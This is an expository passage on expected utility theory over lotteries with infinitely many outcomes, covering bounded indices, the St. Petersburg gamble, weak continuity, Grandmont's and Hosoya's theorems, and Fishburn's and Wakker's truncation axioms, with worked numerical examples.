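The theorem for countable lotteries goes back to a 1954 book by David Blackwell and Meyer Girshick. As Fishburn states it, their main condition concerns two infinite sequences of lotteries, P₁, P₂, … and Q₁, Q₂, …, mixed with the same weights. If each Qᵢ is at least as good as the corresponding Pᵢ, and at least one with positive weight is better, then the mixture of the Qs is better than the mixture of the Ps. Together with completeness, transitivity and the Archimedean axiom, this condition gives an index u whose average ranks all countable lotteries. The index must be bounded, since an unbounded one would give some countable lottery an infinite average.

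Blackwell and Girshick's condition becomes a dominance principle for lotteries with infinitely many outcomes if every Pᵢ and Qᵢ is a sure outcome, and it becomes ordinary independence if the two lists differ in a single place. Their axioms do not list dominance by name, which is another reason why accounts of the result often fail to mention it.

Fishburn (1967), in *Bounded Expected Utility*, starts from the same set of lotteries and points out that it contains every infinite mixture of its members. The argument for a bounded index depends mainly on this closure, which allows someone to combine ever better outcomes into one lottery, S, that the preference must then rank. The set of simple lotteries is closed only under finite mixing, so an unbounded index causes no trouble there. Fishburn's 1970 book, one chapter of which grew out of the 1967 paper, lists closure among the "structural" conditions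 on the set of lotteries, separate from the axioms about preference. The assumption that is easiest to doubt is therefore not one of the preference axioms.

If the index u is bounded and the domain contains all countable lotteries, the expected-utility formula holds on the whole domain. The St. Petersburg construction, with ever better lotteries in place of ever better outcomes, shows that U is bounded too. (Fishburn first separates each lottery's outcomes into those above and those below a middling one.) Any countable lottery can be split into its first n outcomes and its tail. U of the lottery is then the probability-weighted sum of the first n utilities, plus the tail's probability times the tail's value. As n grows, the tail's probability shrinks to zero while its value stays between fixed limits, so the tail's contribution vanishes and U of the lottery equals the average of u.

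In Fishburn's example, a player has the utility index x/(|x| + 10,000), where x is the change in wealth, and must pay $100 to play the St. Petersburg game. The expected utility of playing is about −0.009, compared with 0 for staying out, so the player declines.

### Must a person rank the gamble?

An old objection to the game is that nobody could pay the prizes. Suppose the bank has 2⁴⁰ dollars, about $1.1 trillion, and pays it all out if the first 40 tosses land tails. Each of the first 40 prizes adds $1 to the average payoff, and the chance of 40 tails adds one more, so the average is only $41. Doubling the bank's funds would add another dollar. With the same bank, Menger's version would be worth about $76 to a player with a logarithmic index.

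The bank's limited funds help to explain why people won't pay much for a ticket, but they don't show that an unbounded index is safe. They limit the prize to some maximum M, and any index that rises with money is then bounded above by u(M). The theorem concerns outcomes with no such limit. Some gambles of this kind also don't need a bank, since someone might be uncertain about how many people will ever live.

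Wakker objects more generally that completeness is the most questionable condition in decision theory when the set of alternatives is large, and he credits Menger with seeing the underlying problem. Wakker thinks a theory should require a person to rank simple lotteries and any others with finite expected utility, such as normal distributions over utility, but need not require a ranking of the rest.

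Giving up completeness for the gamble would not be enough to escape the conclusion, however, because the derivation above does not assume that S is comparable with z. Dominance ranks S above each truncation, transitivity then ranks it above z, and so the Archimedean axiom applies to it. One must also exempt S from at least one of these other axioms. Wakker does so by imposing axioms only on a set of lotteries that excludes S.

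There are four ways to respond to the theorem.

- One can shrink the domain, as Fishburn (1975), in *Unbounded Expected Utility*, does with axioms that admit some lotteries with infinitely many outcomes and still allow an unbounded index.
- One can accept a bounded index, as Cramer's cap implies, and refuse some small chances however large the prize.
- One can drop the Archimedean axiom and let the gamble be worth more than any sure prize at any positive probability, although a strict form of dominance then leads to the argument that the gamble is better than itself.
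- One can drop dominance, and then the value of the gamble need have nothing to do with the values of its truncations.

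## A shrinking chance of a growing prize: why weak continuity gives a continuous and bounded index

The St. Petersburg argument depends on a gamble with infinitely many prizes, so a person who ranks only simple lotteries can have an unbounded index. Weak continuity, a condition economists often add, rules out an unbounded index even for this person.

Suppose someone ranks lotteries by average payoff, so that u(x) = x. In a sequence of tickets, ticket n pays 2ⁿ⁺¹ dollars with probability 2⁻ⁿ and nothing otherwise. Every ticket has an average payoff of $2, so this person prefers each one to a sure $1.

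These tickets converge weakly to a sure $0. If f is a continuous function whose values all lie between −B and B, its average under ticket n differs from f($0) by at most 2B × 2⁻ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. Every ticket is at least as good as a sure $1, so weak continuity requires a sure $0 to be at least as good as a sure $1. The person prefers $1 to $0, so their preference is not weakly continuous.

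With the bounded index x/(x + 100), a sure $1 is worth about 0.0099, and the tickets lose their appeal as n grows.

| Ticket | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payoff | Average of x/(x + 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | $4 | $2 | 0.0192 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | $64 | $2 | 0.0122 |
| 6 | 1 in 64 | $128 | $2 | 0.0088 |
| 20 | about 1 in a million | $2,097,152 | $2 | 0.00000095 |

This person takes the first five tickets over the sure dollar and refuses all the others, so the sequence causes no conflict.

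Every lottery here has at most two outcomes and a finite average. The example doesn't violate the Archimedean axiom, which only varies the weights on fixed lotteries, whereas these prizes grow as their probability falls.

### Grandmont's theorem

Jean-Michel Grandmont published the general result in 1972. Suppose that a person has a complete and transitive preference over all lotteries on a space of outcomes such as sums of money. The preference satisfies independence and weak continuity if and only if it ranks the lotteries by the average of some continuous and bounded index u. Foldes (1972), in *Expected utility and continuity*, treated the same question. Hosoya gives a short proof of a version for simple lotteries alone.

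An index exists because weak continuity implies the Archimedean axiom. Suppose P is better than Q, and let R be a third lottery. As n grows, the mixtures that give weight 1/n to R and the rest to P converge weakly to P. If all of them were at most as good as Q, then P would be too, so some mixture must be better than Q. The other half of the axiom follows in the same way.

*The index cannot jump.* If u jumps upwards next to some outcome x, then there are outcomes x₁, x₂, … approaching x whose utilities all exceed u(x) by more than some fixed ε > 0. Mixing x with a small enough positive chance of x₁ gives a lottery whose utility lies strictly between u(x) and u(x) + ε. Every xₙ is better than this lottery. Since the sure outcomes xₙ converge weakly to x, weak continuity requires x to be at least as good as the lottery, but x is worse. A downward jump leads to the same contradiction with the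 rankings reversed.

*The index cannot be unbounded.* Suppose that u has no upper limit, and scale it so that u(y) = 0 and u(z) = 1 for some outcome y and a better outcome z. For every n there is an outcome xₙ with utility above 2ⁿ. A lottery that gives xₙ with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and y otherwise, has expected utility above 1, so it is better than z. These lotteries converge weakly to y, which is worse than z, and this violates weak continuity.

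The argument for a lower bound is the same, and it applies even when the sums of money are small. Suppose u(x) is the base-2 logarithm of a person's final wealth, so a wealth of $1 has utility 0. Let lottery n leave the person with 2^(−2ⁿ) dollars with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and with $1 otherwise. Every lottery has expected utility −1, the utility of 50 cents, so the person would rather have a sure 60 cents. Yet the lotteries converge weakly to a sure $1, which the person prefers to 60 cents.

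Conversely, if u is bounded and continuous, its average converges by the definition of weak convergence, so no ranking can reverse in the limit.

Under weak continuity, a person's ranking of simple lotteries also determines their ranking of all other lotteries, including those with infinitely many outcomes, because every lottery is the weak limit of simple ones. The St. Petersburg gamble, for example, is the limit of its truncations. U therefore equals the average of u for every lottery. Grandmont's theorem gives this result without the dominance condition used in the previous section's proof for countable lotteries.

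### Why the proof by duality yields a bounded function

Grandmont himself treats lotteries as points in a vector space. In Hosoya's outline, he starts from a 1954 theorem by Gérard Debreu, which represents a weakly continuous preference by a weakly continuous function U on lotteries. Given independence, Herstein and Milnor's result makes U affine. Grandmont then extends U to a continuous linear function on *signed measures*, which are combinations of lotteries with positive or negative weights.

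Continuity at zero means that U is small whenever the averages of some finite list of bounded continuous functions, f₁ to fₖ, are small. If all k averages are zero for some signed measure, they are also zero for every multiple of it, so U is small on every multiple. Because U is linear, it must then be zero on that measure. By an elementary fact about duality, a linear function that is zero wherever k other linear functions are all zero is a weighted sum of those k functions. So U is the average of c₁f₁ + … + cₖfₖ for some numbers c₁ to cₖ. This sum is the index u, and it is bounded and continuous because f₁ to fₖ are.

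Dentcheva and Ruszczyński (2012), in *Common Mathematical Foundations of Expected Utility and Dual Utility Theories*, derive U geometrically, much as in the proof of Hausner's theorem. The differences P − Q, with P better than Q, again form a convex cone. The Archimedean axiom leaves room around every point of the cone in every direction, so a single cut puts the whole cone strictly on one side, and one utility is enough. They then obtain u from a theorem by Stefan Banach about continuous linear functions.

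### Indices that jump, and lotteries without a price

A preference can satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and dominance and still have an index that jumps. The two-jump index of Delbaen and colleagues is 0 for debts, 1 from $0 to $1 and 2 above $1. It could describe someone who cares only about staying out of debt and being able to outbid a rival who has exactly $1. This person ranks all lotteries on the real line by the average of the index, so the preference satisfies the axioms. It satisfies dominance because the index never falls as wealth rises.

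The preference isn't weakly continuous at either jump. The sure sums $2, $1.50, $1.33 and so on, approaching $1, all have utility 2, so each is better than a coin flip between $1 and $2, which has expected utility 1.5. But their limit, a sure $1, is worse than the coin flip. Similarly, a coin flip between a $1 debt and $0 is better than any sure debt, however small, but worse than a sure $0.

The coin flip between $1 and $2 also has no certainty equivalent. The person would sell the ticket for any sum above $1 but not for $1 itself, so no price makes them indifferent. Under this index, lotteries can have any expected utility from 0 to 2, but sure sums can have only three of those values. Delbaen and colleagues point out that certainty equivalents can fail to exist even when the index rises strictly everywhere, if it has jumps. A jump leaves a gap between the utilities of sure sums, and mixing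 outcomes from either side of it produces lotteries whose expected utilities lie in the gap.

This suggests a less demanding condition than weak continuity, that every simple lottery has a certainty equivalent. In the 1930s Andrey Kolmogorov, Mitio Nagumo, Bruno de Finetti and others studied averages of numbers. They assumed strict dominance and the existence of a certainty equivalent, and obtained a continuous, increasing index. If the index is a strictly increasing function of money, it is continuous exactly when the condition holds. The condition doesn't make the index bounded. For someone with u(x) = x, the certainty equivalent of every simple lottery is its average payoff.

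Delbaen and colleagues also consider dropping weak continuity while keeping dominance. They show that independence, the Archimedean axiom and dominance give an expected-utility representation for all lotteries on an interval of sums of money, with a bounded index that never falls but may jump. If every lottery has a highest and a lowest possible payoff, the index may also be unbounded. When payoffs range over the whole real line, a stronger kind of dominance, which favours less risky lotteries as well as higher payoffs, makes the index concave and continuous, and every such lottery has a certainty equivalent.

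### Hosoya's repair: continuity one region at a time

Grandmont's theorem excludes Bernoulli's logarithm, Cramer's square root and the power functions that economists commonly use for wealth, all of which are continuous but unbounded. Hosoya (2023), in *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories*, needed a continuous but unbounded index to compare two theories of utility, so he introduced a weaker condition, *sequential continuity*.

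A preference is sequentially continuous if there is a sequence of closed sets X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on that together cover every outcome, with each set in the interior of the next, and the preference is weakly continuous on the lotteries confined to each set. The condition does not restrict sequences of lotteries whose prizes eventually leave every set.

If someone ranks lotteries by average payoff and no payoff is below zero, Xₘ can be the set of sums from $0 to m dollars. Each of these sets contains the prizes of only finitely many of the shrinking-chance tickets. With m = 1,000, for example, the set contains the prizes of tickets 1 to 8 but not the $1,024 prize of ticket 9. A finite list of tickets never gets arbitrarily close to a sure $0, so the contradiction disappears.

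Hosoya proves that a preference over simple lotteries has a continuous index if and only if it satisfies independence and sequential continuity. If u is continuous, then it is bounded and continuous on each set Xₙ of outcomes with utilities between −n and n, so the preference is weakly continuous there. Conversely, weak continuity on each Xₙ gives a bounded continuous index for that set. These indices agree once they share a zero and a unit, so they join into one function on all outcomes.

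The joined function is continuous because every outcome lies in the interior of some set. Without that requirement the theorem would be false. For example, suppose an index is 0 up to $1 and 1 above it, and let Xₙ contain all sums up to $1 and all sums from 1 + 1/n dollars upwards. These sets are closed, they grow with n, and together they cover all sums of money. The index is continuous on each set because a gap separates $1 from the higher sums. But it jumps at $1, which is not in the interior of any of the sets.

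| Index | Outcomes | A suitable Xₙ |
|---|---|---|
| √x | $0 upwards | $0 to n² dollars |
| log₂ x | all positive sums | 2⁻ⁿ to 2ⁿ dollars |

The theorem also holds for lotteries with *compact support*. For sums of money, this means that the possible payoffs lie in a closed interval of finite length within the outcome space. Hosoya accepts the restriction as unavoidable, since an unbounded index may have no average under a lottery whose payoffs range more widely.

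The restriction excludes many lotteries that cause no trouble. A normally distributed payoff has no highest or lowest value, so the theorem does not apply to it. With a logarithmic index, the theorem doesn't even cover a lottery that pays a positive amount up to $1, with all amounts equally likely, because its payoffs come arbitrarily close to zero. Yet this lottery has a finite average utility, equal to that of a sure 37 cents. Covering such lotteries requires a stricter definition of convergence, which a later section introduces.

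One such approach, by David Dillenberger and R. Vijay Krishna, lets u grow up to a chosen limit and adjusts the notion of convergence to match. Hosoya finds it odd that the notion of convergence depends on the preference it is supposed to test. His own proof is open to a similar complaint, since it picks the sets Xₙ by the values of u. The complaint has little force for money, because the intervals from 1/n to n dollars work for every continuous index on positive sums, so one could fix them before learning anything about the person.

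### Is continuity only a technical condition?

Spinu and Wakker report that Kenneth Arrow and Jacques Drèze regarded continuity as "merely technical". The argument is that if someone's choices otherwise fit expected utility, no finite record of them could show a violation of weak continuity. Suppose a person has chosen each of the first 40 tickets over a sure $1. An index that equals x up to 2⁴¹ dollars and is constant after that fits all 40 choices, and it is continuous and bounded. A jump in the index is just as hard to detect, because a very steep slope would explain the same choices. On this view the assumption has no drawback, and it lets economists use the average formula for every lottery.

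Delbaen and colleagues also call weak continuity primarily technical, but they see this as a reason to do without it. A condition that no choice can refute needs other support, and they doubt that a rational person has any reason to obey it. Spinu and Wakker add that it is unclear how much of continuity can be observed once other axioms are assumed.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "continuity", which covers conditions of very different strength. The keywords of *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory* list twelve, from "mixture-continuous" to "jointly-continuous". *Continuity Postulates and Solvability Axioms in Economic Theory and in Mathematical Psychology* (2022) includes the proposal that the main empirical content of a continuity assumption is a *solvability* condition. For lotteries, this means that if P is better than Q and Q is better than R, some mixture of P and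 R is exactly as good as Q. On this proposal, it would be more natural to assume solvability openly than to strengthen it into a condition whose further consequences for finite data are unclear.

Bauch (2024), in *Independence and indifferent points imply continuity*, shows why indifference between two different lotteries can replace continuity when there are only three prizes, so that the lotteries form a triangle. If a person is indifferent between two different lotteries, independence makes them indifferent between all lotteries on the line through those two, and likewise along every parallel line. These lines fill the triangle, and crossing them in one direction always leads to better lotteries, unless the person is indifferent between all of them. Either way, the ranking is an expected-utility ranking. The cautious person who puts safety before money is never indifferent between two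 different lotteries over death, £0 and £1, so a single indifference would show that someone does not rank these lotteries as the cautious person does.

However, Bauch's result does not help us decide whether to accept weak continuity on unbounded outcome spaces. Any index on finitely many prizes is bounded, and it is continuous because the prizes are separate points. Weak continuity is stronger than the Archimedean axiom only when there are infinitely many outcomes.

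Weak continuity has consequences for what a person should choose, because it makes the index bounded, and anyone with a bounded index refuses some small chances however large the prize. Whether a rational person must do so is a substantive question, and someone who assumes weak continuity has already answered yes. The defence of the assumption is that ticket 40 is almost the same as nothing, since its holder wins nothing in all but one case in about a trillion. A person who ranks by average payoff will reply that the ticket's prize is about $2.2 trillion and that its average payoff is $2, the same as every other ticket's. As Zimper and Assa (2019) observe in *Preferences over rich sets of random variables*, choosing a concept of continuity amounts to deciding which gambles a person perceives as similar.

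Weak continuity can also replace other axioms. Mononen's *Expected Utility Without Linearity* studies people who cancel the common outcomes when they compare two lotteries with the same probability tree, an assumption weaker than independence. Adding either dominance or weak continuity is enough to make such a person an expected-utility maximiser, so it is hard to describe weak continuity as merely technical.

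Dentcheva and Ruszczyński call continuity under weak convergence "rather strong" and consider a weaker version, which treats two random payoffs as close only if the average size of the difference between them is small. This version does not count the shrinking-chance tickets as approaching zero, but it also does not guarantee that a utility index exists.

Hosoya's theorem weakens the case for assuming weak continuity to get a continuous index. On simple lotteries, we can require small changes in money to make small changes in utility without also requiring utility to be bounded. Boundedness needs a separate argument, either that very improbable prizes hardly matter or that we need to rank lotteries such as the St. Petersburg gamble.

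### Continuity against diversification

Assa and Zimper (2017), in *Preferences over all random variables*, show that a form of continuity close to weak continuity also conflicts with a liking for diversification. A *random variable* assigns a sum of money to each state of the world, and a person must be able to compare any two. Random variables *converge in probability* to a limit if the chance that they differ from it by more than any fixed amount shrinks to zero. A preference is *convex* if averaging the payoffs of acceptable gambles state by state, as a diversified portfolio does, always gives another acceptable gamble. Mixing lotteries, by contrast, averages probabilities.

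A complete preference cannot be both convex and continuous under this notion of convergence unless it is trivial, meaning that no gamble ranks strictly between two others. The result applies when states can be divided into events of arbitrarily small probability, and its proof again uses shrinking chances. Suppose that a person prefers a sure $1 to nothing. Divide the states into 1,000 equally likely events, and let gamble i pay $1 except in event i, where the person loses $1,999. Each gamble has only a 0.1% chance of differing from a sure $1. If 1,000 events are too few to make every gamble better than nothing, continuity ensures that some larger number is enough, with the loss scaled up to match.

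An equal share of all 1,000 gambles is a sure loss of $1, because whatever happens, 999 of them pay $1 and the other loses $1,999. A person who likes diversification must find this sure loss at least as good as nothing. The same construction can produce a sure loss of any size, or any other random variable, so every gamble would have to be at least as good as nothing.

A person who ranks gambles by average payoff refuses each of the 1,000 gambles, because each has an average payoff of −$1. Their preferences violate continuity. A person with the bounded index x/(1 + |x|) accepts each gamble, because it is worth about 0.4985, close to the 0.5 of a sure $1, but refuses the diversified portfolio, which is worth −0.5.

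The result implies that an expected-utility index on the whole real line can be neither concave nor convex unless it is constant. A concave index, which expresses aversion to risk at every level of wealth, is unbounded below unless it is constant. The index x/(1 + |x|) is bounded, and it is concave for gains and convex for losses. A person with this index avoids risk when winning but seeks it when losing, and prefers an even chance of losing $3 or nothing to a sure loss of $1.50. Assa and Zimper compare this to *prospect theory*, a descriptive theory of choice that assumes the same pattern.

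The conflict also disappears if no gamble can lose money, since x/(1 + x) is bounded, continuous and concave for all x ≥ 0. Assa and Zimper think it unnatural to assume people have no preferences about losses. Smaller domains don't always remove the conflict. In the published version of their paper on rich sets (2020), Zimper and Assa extend the analysis to some collections of random variables that each have at most two possible outcomes.

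Assa and Zimper defend convergence in probability against the alternatives. The crudest of these counts a sequence as converging only if it eventually stops changing. Every preference is then continuous, but payoffs of 1 − 1/k dollars do not converge to $1. They also argue that convergence in probability extends the familiar notions of convergence for random variables with a finite average, since any sequence that converges in the familiar sense also converges in probability. The reverse does not hold, because the shrinking-chance tickets converge to zero in probability while their average distance from zero stays at $2. The defence works against the crudest alternative, but it does not show that a person must regard those tickets as nearly worthless.

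## A preference that looks at the tail: when the axioms hold but expected utility fails

Weak continuity makes U equal to the average of u for every lottery, but it also forces u to be bounded and continuous. If we drop it and rely on independence, the Archimedean axiom and dominance instead, then on some domains a preference can satisfy all three and still not be an expected-utility preference.

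### A value that depends only on the tail

Delbaen and colleagues give an example, adapted from a textbook by Hans Föllmer and Alexander Schied, in which the outcomes are positive sums of money. The value U of a lottery is the limit, as t grows without bound, of t² times the chance that the lottery pays at least $t. The domain contains every lottery for which this limit exists and is finite.

Every lottery with a highest possible payoff has value 0, because the chance of receiving at least $t is zero once t exceeds that payoff. A sure million dollars therefore has value 0. Another lottery, which we can call tail-1, pays at least $t with probability 1/t², for every t from 1 upwards. Multiplying this probability by t² always gives 1, so tail-1 has value 1. Half the time it pays less than $1.42, and it pays more than $100 only once in 10,000 plays on average. Tail-4 pays at least $t with probability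 4/t², for every t from 2 upwards, and has value 4.

| Lottery | Chance of at least $t, for large t | Value U | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sure $1,000,000 | 0 | 0 | $1,000,000 |
| Tail-1 | 1/t² | 1 | $2 |
| Tail-4 | 4/t² | 4 | $4 |
| Even chance of tail-4 or $1,000,000 | 2/t² | 2 | $500,002 |

A person who ranks lotteries by U prefers tail-1 to a sure million dollars.

The last row illustrates why the axioms hold. The chance of reaching $t under a mixture is the weighted average of the chances under the lotteries mixed, so the value of a mixture is the weighted average of their values. U is therefore affine, and any ranking by an affine functional is complete, transitive, independent and Archimedean. For example, mixing tail-4 with a sure million gives a lottery worth 4p, where p is the weight on tail-4, so the mixture is better than tail-1 if p is above 25% and worse if it is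 below. The ranking also respects dominance, because if one lottery has at least as high a chance as another of reaching every level t, its product is at least as large at every t, and so is its value.

However, no utility function u represents this ranking by expected utility. The person is indifferent between all sure sums, so u would have to be constant. Every lottery would then have the same expected utility, but the person is not indifferent between tail-1 and a sure million.

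The person's indifference between $1 and $1 million is odd, but the problem remains without it. Let V be U plus the average of x/(x + 100). V is affine because both of its parts are, and a person who ranks by V always prefers more money to less. The V of a sure sum x is x/(x + 100), so this is the only possible index, up to its zero and unit. The average of this index under tail-1 is about 0.019, but V of tail-1 is about 1.019. The person therefore prefers tail-1 to every sure sum, since the V of a sure sum is always below 1. A thinner tail distorts the ranking less. A lottery that pays at least $t with probability 0.01/t², from 10 cents upwards, has an average payoff of 20 cents, and this person finds it as good as a sure $1.21.

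### Why the axioms leave U free

A lottery with infinitely many outcomes, such as tail-1, is not a finite mixture of sure sums, even if we allow negative weights. Spinu and Wakker describe such lotteries as linearly independent of the sure outcomes. So we can fix u for every sum of money, which fixes U for every simple lottery, and still choose a value for tail-1.

Expected utility can fail while the axioms hold even when no prize is large. Suppose a person values a lottery by adding up probability times payoff, but only over payoffs that have positive probability. For simple lotteries this is the average payoff. A lottery that pays an amount drawn uniformly between $50 and $100 gives each amount probability zero, so the person values it at $0. This ranking satisfies independence and the Archimedean axiom, but it violates dominance because it places a sure $50 above a lottery that never pays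 less than $50.

Without dominance, a person can rank every lottery and still have an unbounded index. Let the outcomes be whole-dollar sums from $0 upwards, and let S be the St. Petersburg gamble. We start a list with all the sure sums and S, then keep adding lotteries, each of which is not a finite weighted combination of those already listed, until no more can be added. Every lottery is then a finite weighted combination of listed ones in exactly one way, so we can choose any values for the listed lotteries, and the values of all others follow. We choose x for each sure sum of x dollars and 0 for every other listed lottery, including S.

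This preference over all lotteries on these outcomes is complete and transitive and satisfies independence and the Archimedean axiom, and its index, u(x) = x, is unbounded. The truncations of S have values 1, 2, 3 and so on, but S itself is no better than a sure $0. The first two axioms alone therefore do not bound the index, even when the domain contains every lottery.

As a result, this preference ranks the gamble's tails bizarrely. S gives its first ten prizes with their usual probabilities, which contributes 10 to its value. With the remaining probability of 1/1,024, it gives its tail, the lottery over all later prizes. Since S has value 0, the tail must have value −10,240, so the person would rather have nothing than a lottery whose smallest prize is $2,048.

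Nobody could hold this preference in practice, because the proof that the list exists uses the axiom of choice and gives no way to write the list out. The example shows only that independence and the Archimedean axiom do not imply a bounded index. The tail ranking has an explicit formula and respects dominance, but its domain excludes many lotteries.

### Two axioms that tie U to the average

In 1975 Fishburn published axioms that are necessary and sufficient for all lotteries in the domain to have finite expected utilities that rank them correctly. The axioms do not require the utility index to be bounded. His simpler version covers countably additive lotteries. The domain must contain all sure outcomes, every mixture of its members, and the lottery that results from restricting any member to an interval of outcomes, such as those no better than x. Given an affine U on such a domain, Spinu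 and Wakker state the two remaining axioms as follows.

- *Dominance against sure outcomes*, much as in the St. Petersburg argument. A lottery is at least as good as y for certain if all its outcomes are, and at most as good if none of them is better than y.
- *Truncation.* If a lottery P is better than a simple lottery Q, then for some outcome x, P restricted to outcomes no better than x is still at least as good as Q. If P is worse than Q, then for some y, P restricted to outcomes no worse than y is still at most as good as Q.

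To restrict a lottery in this way, imagine drawing again whenever the prize is above x.

The tail ranking U trivially satisfies the truncation axiom. All sums of money are equally good to this person, so every payoff is "no better than x" and the restriction removes nothing. But U violates dominance against sure outcomes. A sure $1 is at least as good as every payoff of tail-1, so dominance requires it to be at least as good as tail-1, yet the person prefers tail-1.

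U satisfied the earlier version of dominance because that version compares amounts of money, whereas Fishburn's axiom compares outcomes by the person's preferences. The two versions agree when the person always prefers more money. Delbaen and colleagues mention that U violates Fishburn's axiom, which they call the sure-thing principle. Spinu and Wakker warn that most of the literature uses that name for a different condition.

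V shows the reverse pattern. It satisfies dominance against sure outcomes, because more money is always better and a lottery with a highest payoff gets no added value from a tail. But it violates truncation. V ranks tail-1 above a sure $10, which has value 0.091, yet cutting off the large payoffs at any point removes the entire tail term.

| Tail-1, cut at | Value if we draw again above the cut | Value if we pay the cut-off sum instead |
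|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0.0177 | 0.0185 |
| $100 | 0.0190 | 0.0191 |
| $1,000 | 0.0191 | 0.0191 |
| no cut | 1.0191 | 1.0191 |

This is a good reason to want the axiom. Suppose the seller of tail-1 caps prizes at $1 trillion. The cap affects about one play in a trillion trillion, but for this person the ticket goes from better than any sure sum to worth $1.94.

The right-hand column uses the truncation that Wakker introduced. He moves all the probability above the cut to the cut itself. Fishburn spreads it over the remaining outcomes in proportion to their probabilities, and de Finetti had moved it to zero. *Truncation-continuity* is Wakker's condition that, for every lottery P in the domain and every simple lottery Q,

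1. if P is better than Q, there is an outcome x such that P truncated from above at x belongs to the domain and is still better than Q;
2. if P is worse than Q, there is an outcome y such that P truncated from below at y belongs to the domain and is still worse than Q.

The choice between the two methods matters for lotteries that are only finitely additive. In Wakker's example, a lottery pays $1 with probability one half. Otherwise it pays one of the sums $1/2, $1/3, $1/4 and so on, each with probability zero, and the payoff is then almost certainly smaller than any given positive amount. The average payoff is 50 cents, so a person who ranks lotteries by their average prefers a sure 75 cents. If we raise all payoffs below 10 cents to 10 cents, the average becomes 55 cents and the person still prefers the sure 75 cents. If we instead draw again whenever the payoff is below 10 cents, the lottery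 pays $1 for certain, and the preference reverses. The same happens at any positive cutoff below $1, so this person, who maximises expected utility, violates Fishburn's truncation axiom. For countably additive lotteries, the axiom remains a necessary condition for expected utility.

### One inequality from each axiom

Wakker's theorem for lotteries assumes that the domain contains all simple lotteries, that the preference is complete and transitive on the whole domain, and that it satisfies independence and the Archimedean axiom on the simple lotteries. It also assumes truncation-continuity, that every lottery is exactly as good as some simple lottery, and *conditional monotonicity*, a form of dominance. Conditional monotonicity requires that if a lottery is split into finitely many parts, and every outcome in each part is at least as good as a simple lottery assigned to that part, then the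 whole lottery is at least as good as the corresponding mixture of those simple lotteries. The same must hold with "at most as good" in place of "at least as good". Under these conditions, every lottery in the domain has a finite expected utility, and the person prefers the lottery with the higher one. The domain need not be closed under mixing, so it could consist of the simple lotteries, the normal distributions and their truncations.

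The proof starts with lotteries whose outcomes all lie between a worst and a best. The earlier argument for lotteries between $0 and $100 rounded payoffs up and down, which requires sums of money, but Wakker's method works with outcomes of any kind. Give the worst outcome utility 0 and the best utility 1, and sort the outcomes into four equal bands by utility. An outcome in the third band, between 0.5 and 0.75, is at least as good as a 50% chance of the best outcome (with the worst otherwise) and no better than a 75% chance. Replacing every outcome with the lower chance for its band gives a simple lottery no better than the original, and using the upper chances gives one no worse. The average utilities of these two lotteries differ by 0.25. With m bands the difference is 1/m, which shrinks to zero as m grows, so U must equal the average of u.

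Now take a lottery P with a worst outcome but no best one, such as tail-1. Then U(P) is at least the average of u under P. By dominance, P is at least as good as P truncated from above at any x. The truncated lottery has a best outcome, so its value is its average utility. U(P) is therefore at least each of these averages, which rise to the average of u under P as x increases. Since U(P) is finite, the average of u under P is finite too.

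*U is at most the average of u.* Suppose U(P) were higher. Then some simple lottery Q would have a value strictly between the average of u under P and U(P), so P would be better than Q. By truncation-continuity, P truncated at some x would also be better than Q. But the truncated lottery's value is its average utility, which is at most the average under P and therefore below the value of Q, a contradiction.

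V satisfies the first inequality and violates the second, since V of tail-1 is 1.019 and the average utility is 0.019. Any value above 0.019 would be compatible with dominance on this domain. For lotteries with a best outcome but no worst one, the two axioms switch roles, so dominance prevents U from being too high and truncation from below prevents it from being too low.

Lotteries that are unbounded in both directions can have infinite expected gains and infinite expected losses, which leaves their expected utility undefined. Dominance does not constrain their value, because no simple lottery dominates them or is dominated by them. Truncation-continuity excludes them. If such a lottery had a finite value, it would be better than some simple lottery Q, and its truncation from above would also have to be better than Q. But the truncated lottery has bounded gains and infinite expected losses,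 so dominance puts its value below every real number.

The St. Petersburg gamble S passes the truncation test when u(x) = x. If S is better than every simple lottery, then for any simple lottery Q, a late enough truncation of S is also better than Q. Wakker's theorem excludes S because no simple lottery is exactly as good as S.

These conditions use the preference to decide which lotteries belong in its domain. Wakker avoids circularity by building the domain in stages. The person first ranks simple lotteries, then lotteries with both a best and a worst outcome. A lottery with a worst outcome but no best one enters next if the person prefers some simple lottery to every simple lottery that the new one dominates. For someone who ranks by average payoff, tail-1 qualifies, because every simple lottery it dominates has an average below $2 and is therefore worse than a sure $3. The St. Petersburg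 gamble doesn't qualify, because it dominates simple lotteries with arbitrarily high averages. Lotteries unbounded in both directions enter last, if their truncations have already been admitted.

In 1970 the statistician Morris DeGroot took another approach, measuring u on simple lotteries and then admitting every lottery with finite expected utility. Wakker objects that this defines the domain by utilities instead of choices, and that deriving expected utility from conditions that already use utility is close to a tautology. In special cases, one can recognise such lotteries without measuring u. For example, if payoffs cannot fall below $0 and the person is risk-averse at every level of wealth, any lottery with a finite average payoff also has finite expected utility.

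Wakker calls truncation-continuity observable, meaning that it refers only to choices, but no finite number of choices can refute it. Suppose a person prefers tail-1 to a sure $10 but prefers the $10 to tail-1 capped at $100, at $1,000 and at $1 trillion. The condition could still hold, because the person might prefer tail-1 to the $10 at some higher cap. The Archimedean axiom has the same limitation, and both need a defence that does not come from data.

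### When dominance alone is enough

Delbaen and colleagues avoid truncation axioms by enlarging the domain to all countably additive lotteries over an interval of sums of money. Their main theorem is that, on this domain, independence, the Archimedean axiom and dominance in terms of money imply expected utility with a bounded utility index.

The proof first uses dominance to establish a kind of continuity. For some fixed number M, moving a probability ε from some payoffs to others never changes U by more than Mε. If there were no such M, then for every k some shift of probability of at most 2⁻ᵏ would raise U by at least 1. By dominance, the downward part of each shift only lowers U, so we can discard it and carry out all the upward parts together. Their total probability is at most 1, so the result is still a lottery, but U would have to be infinite there, as in the St. Petersburg argument.

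It follows that u is bounded, because replacing one sure sum with another moves a probability of 1. Truncating a lottery far enough out moves very little probability, so it barely changes U. The value of any lottery is therefore the limit of the values of its truncations. For lotteries with a highest and a lowest payoff, U is the average of u by the earlier rounding argument, which needs some care where u jumps.

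The tail ranking has no such M. Tail-1 pays more than $1,000 in one play in a million, and cutting off those plays lowers U from 1 to 0. The theorem doesn't apply to the tail ranking only because the domain omits some lotteries.

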